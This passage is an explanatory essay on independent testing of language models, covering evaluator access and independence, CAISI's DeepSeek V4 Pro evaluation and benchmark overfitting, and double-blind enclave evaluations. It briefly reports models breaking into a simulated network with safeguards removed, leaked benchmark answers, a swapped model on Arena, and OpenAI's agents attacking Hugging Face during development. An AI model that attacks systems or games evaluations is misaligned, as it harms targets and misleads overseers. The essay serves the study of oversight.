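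Organisers can freeze an open-weight model by keeping a copy. With a closed model, they would have to accept the company's word that it had not changed the version on its servers. They could repeat some questions to check, but many models' answers vary even when the model stays the same. A company could also route questions to a different model or to hidden tools without anyone outside noticing. Cruz and Aji therefore want separate rankings for open and closed models, with less confidence in the closed ranking.

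Leading developers have little reason to enter. They already get publicity from scores they choose, and a poor result in a single public test would be hard to explain away. Cruz and Aji offer a citable result and perhaps an award, which will matter more to a university group than to a company that sells a famous model. But organisers don't need permission to test a model that is already on sale, and WMT added GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to its 2025 test this way. An Olympiad could do the same, although it would miss unreleased models, and the companies would not have promised to leave the released ones unchanged during the test.

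## Who runs the test, and who may see it

Any shared test must be run by an organisation that the entrants accept. In the speech and translation campaigns, NIST entered no system of its own, published its rules in advance and let every group see every result. Most organisations that now test language models don't build them either. They differ more in who funds them, what companies let them see and what they are free to publish.

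### Government institutes

A NIST unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now plays a similar role for language models. It tests AI models, some of them before release. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI builds no models, but it has lost much of its freedom to publish. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. They also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had been told to report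 informally to a White House office.

CAISI still publishes advice on methods. Later that month it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" means the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. Outsiders can therefore criticise CAISI's proposed testing methods, but they can't see the models' results.

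Other parts of NIST still work in the old way. NIST (2024) published a plan in advance for ARIA, a pilot that combined tests of models, deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and trials with users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget of $10 million a year. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results AISI published in December 2026 for three named OpenAI models that had tried to break into a simulated company network. AISI tested the models without their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. It also disclosed that a mistake in the simulated network had given the models an easier start than intended. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding that mistake.

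When Raconteur published *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI had released detailed results for only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its wider findings covered 22 unnamed models. A buyer can learn from such findings that models in general have a weakness, but not which model to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted models to AISI, and both objected that the British and American institutes used different methods. NIST's campaigns avoided this objection because every group took the same test.

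### Non-profits and companies

METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of leading models, has unusually deep access to Anthropic. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

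Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded mainly by donations, so it meets the financial condition better than a firm that sells evaluations. But it can evaluate Anthropic only while the company gives it access, whereas in the translation campaigns the evaluator, NIST, could exclude groups that broke the rules. Reuters reports a concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

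ARC Prize and Epoch AI need less cooperation from AI companies because they usually test models through the same online interfaces that customers use. They can publish what they find, but their questions go to the companies' servers. Epoch AI also had to explain why OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

Companies also write tests. In October 2026, Scale AI released a set of 600 chemistry questions, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). He is right about the need, but Scale AI also sells training data to AI companies, so it has more at stake in the results than NIST had.

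| Evaluator | Money | Usual access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government, $10 million a year | some models before release; open-weight models on machines it controls | White House officials stopped its model reports in June 2026 |
| UK AISI | UK government, about $80 million a year | some models before release, sometimes without safeguards | publishes some results with names and others without |
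| METR | mainly donors | at Anthropic, close to an employee's | Anthropic can remove some details but can't veto findings |
| ARC Prize and Epoch AI | mainly donors | mostly online interfaces | their own decision |
| Scale AI | customers, including AI companies | tests models from many companies | its own decision, within its contracts |

Evaluators with the best access tend to have the least freedom to publish, because a company that shares internal information wants some control over how it is used, and a government may consider the results sensitive.

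### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Shortly before officials stopped its reports, CAISI published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, May 2026), which tested a Chinese open-weight model. Because anyone can download the model, CAISI could run it on cloud computers without sending DeepSeek any questions.

DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI placed it close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks and described two of them, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, as held out and uncontaminated. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

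The two software tests gave very different pictures:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test, SWE-bench, and by 34 on the private one. Overfitting could produce this result. If DeepSeek had trained on SWE-bench's published repairs, or repeatedly chosen model versions by their SWE-bench scores, its model would score well there and much worse on unseen tasks.

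But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, stayed within 3 points of DeepSeek's model on both tests. If DeepSeek had inflated its model's public score more than OpenAI had inflated GPT-5.4 mini's, DeepSeek's model should have fallen behind on PortBench, but it stayed slightly ahead. Either the two scores were inflated by similar amounts, or PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified does.

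The known faults in SWE-bench Verified make the second explanation plausible. OpenAI's audit suggested that a model without inside knowledge could solve at most about 83.6% of the problems. Next to that ceiling, 81% is almost perfect and 74% is not. To put the tests on one scale, we can compare each model's odds of success, counting only the problems that seem solvable:

GPT-5.5: 81 / (83.6 − 81) ≈ 31

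DeepSeek V4 Pro: 74 / (83.6 − 74) ≈ 7.7

GPT-5.5's odds are then about four times as high as those of DeepSeek's model. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Odds compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench, all problems | SWE-bench, solvable problems | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

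With the faulty problems left out, the public and private tests agree fairly well, leaving no gap for overfitting to explain. The calculation is fragile, though, because if GPT-5.5 had scored one point lower or higher on SWE-bench, the 4.0 would have been 2.9 or 6.6. Models may also have solved some faulty problems from memory, and PortBench gives partial marks, so its percentages aren't quite shares of tasks solved. The calculation shows only that a faulty public test could have produced the contrast by itself. It doesn't rule out overfitting by DeepSeek or OpenAI, and OpenAI's own audit found leaked SWE-bench answers in models from three companies.

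A large gap also appeared on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI did not count as held out. The test consists of 285 hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, while GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek's model each solved 32%, though CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's figure from part of the test. So DeepSeek's model could fall well behind even when the questions weren't secret.

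On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and DeepSeek's model scored 46%. CAISI had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini, so the most useful comparison, with that model, is missing. The ARC-AGI-2 set is also less secret than PortBench, because its puzzles reach companies' servers whenever ARC Prize tests their models.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI combined the scores using a simple version of item response theory that assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It rescaled each model's estimated ability so that a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 got 1260 and DeepSeek's model got 800, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of success on a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek's model.

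CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects and then to each test within a subject. Of the nine tests, one covered abstract reasoning, one hacking and three mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counted for 20% of the total and each mathematics test for less than 7%. DeepSeek's model was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, which together made up half of the total. If every test had counted equally, they would have made up a third, and the estimated lag of eight months would probably have been shorter. CAISI's full calculation also drew on other benchmarks, so these shares are only a rough guide. Weighting subjects equally is reasonable, but the estimate depends on that choice as well as on the model.

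CAISI took several precautions that would have counted as good practice in NIST's campaigns. It chose its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which prevents the most obvious kind of selective reporting. It controlled the agent software and computing budgets so that models were comparable. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, which makes it less likely that a setup mistake lowered the model's scores.

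### Checking a private test

Outsiders can't check PortBench in the same way. When CAISI published the results, it had not yet released a full description of the test, and readers can't estimate the sampling error without knowing the number of tasks. They also have to trust that the tasks don't happen to suit American models.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, which the government's AI Action Plan directs it to carry out, should be read with caution. When CAISI published its previous evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that it showed "American AI dominates". CAISI doesn't have a language model of its own, just as NIST didn't have a translation system in its campaigns, but the head of CAISI's department clearly wanted one side to win. The Decoder's *China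 is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed fairly steady.

One reply is to ask a second evaluator. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the results of the British AISI's separate tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, the model matched Claude Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI therefore also found that DeepSeek's model was behind, though by less than eight months on the short tasks. It found that open-weight models in general had narrowed their lag from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. These findings are a useful check on CAISI's hacking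 results but not on the PortBench results.

CAISI could also publish a random sample of its tasks. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, does something similar with AILuminate, a test of whether models give harmful answers. It released 1,200 of more than 24,000 prompts. Critics can look for bad questions in a sample and run other models on it, although developers can practise on it too.

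CAISI could also publish the whole test once a replacement is ready, as NIST did with old translation tests. Until then, it could let a foreign institute inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. DeepSeek's critics and defenders can also test its model on their own tasks, because the weights are public. With a closed model, they would have to send the questions to its developer.

### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

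An evaluator who tests a closed model through an online interface reveals the test questions to the developer. If the developer instead gives the evaluator the model's weights, it risks losing control of something that was very expensive to make and could be dangerous if misused.

Some arrangements protect only the answers. *DEP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the reference answers and the marking program on the evaluator's server. A user fetches the questions, runs the model and sends back its responses for marking. The user never sees the reference answers, but if the model is closed, its developer still receives the questions.

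A double-blind evaluation hides both the questions and the weights by bringing them together in a sealed computer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for this:

1. One side starts a secure enclave, a protected environment on special chips that encrypt everything in memory. The chips create a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroy it when the enclave stops, so the owner of the computer can't read what is inside.
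2. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates its hash. The chip signs these hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it.
3. Each side requests the signed report over the internet, a step called remote attestation. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against those of the software it expects. The report must also contain a fresh random number that the side has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
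4. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve the code. It then releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

The fifth step is difficult because a developer may not want to reveal how its model works, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show most of its code and hide the rest. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send anything out of the enclave, such as adding two tables of numbers.

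### Google DeepMind's pilot

In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. There were two tests, and the participants divided the work like this:

| Participant | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google | the model, the software to run it and the cloud computer |
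| MLCommons | AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed |
| AVERI | encrypted those prompts and judged the model's responses |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | its own private prompts, about harmful content in Singapore, for the second test |
| OpenMined | PySyft, the software that handled submissions and approvals |

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a new organisation founded by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI wants to set standards for AI audits, with levels of assurance that rise as auditors get more access. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops privacy software.

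The AILuminate prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI received the model's responses but couldn't see its weights. Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. An earlier trial with the UK institute and Anthropic, in 2024, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything to protect.

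The pilot is evidence that two organisations can carry out such a test. Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored, so readers can't judge its safety from the pilot.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, according to Trask and colleagues, though that figure comes from earlier work by the chip maker Nvidia and not from a measurement in the pilot. At that rate, encryption would have added about $12 to the $250 cost of running Gemini 2.5 Pro on WMT's 2025 test. Lawyers' and engineers' time is a bigger expense, because the participants had to negotiate agreements and review one another's code. Larger models would require more engineering, because the pilot needed only one Nvidia H100 processor, while the biggest models would need many, with encrypted connections between them.

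The guarantee also depends on trusting a few companies. In principle, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to read the secrets. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system to check its hashes. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or automatically check that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them.

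Because of these gaps, AVERI had less protection than the full design would give it, but still more than a contract would. The gaps don't suggest that Google looked at the prompts. Running the test on another company's cloud would reduce its dependence on Google. Half of the 30 people who wrote *Double Blind Evals* work for Google and the rest for other participants, so an assessment by someone outside the project would also help.

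Even a perfect enclave would prevent only leaks during the test, not selective reporting or adaptive overfitting. A developer could also submit a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did on Arena with Llama 4. A developer that can't see the questions or responses also can't challenge bad marking, which groups in the ATIS tests could do. The evaluator could reveal a few disputed items afterwards, but would then have to replace them.

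CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined (NIST lists it among the unit's news), so the government may eventually test closed models this way.

### What companies have to do

Outside testing still depends largely on companies' willingness to allow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to a general duty to allow such testing. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also treats keeping test data out of training as part of a sound evaluation. It doesn't require a shared test, so companies can satisfy it with different questions from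 different evaluators.

Audit laws, such as the one in Illinois, address a somewhat different problem and don't necessarily require blind testing. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without asking its model any new questions.

In September 2026, leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and by early November the government had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises. A pledge to work with an evaluator also doesn't specify what the evaluator should test or whether the questions should be secret.

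The companies have also promised to embed evaluators, which would give the evaluators more access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed from such a promise, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would embed evaluators too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

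Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a developer monitors its models and responds to problems, which no set of test questions can measure.

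Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. Evaluators could use unseen questions to test a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, but the companies' promises don't require them to. Working inside a company may make it harder to keep questions secret, since the evaluators use the company's hardware.

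Embedded evaluators aren't well placed to compare companies either. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in theory it could give their models the same test. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. That separation protects Anthropic's secrets but would make a joint comparison difficult.

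None of these promises commits every developer to a common blind test. NIST's new Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation offers one, but participation is voluntary. DARPA could expect the groups it funded to take part in its tests, but NIST can't expect the same of companies that raise their own money.
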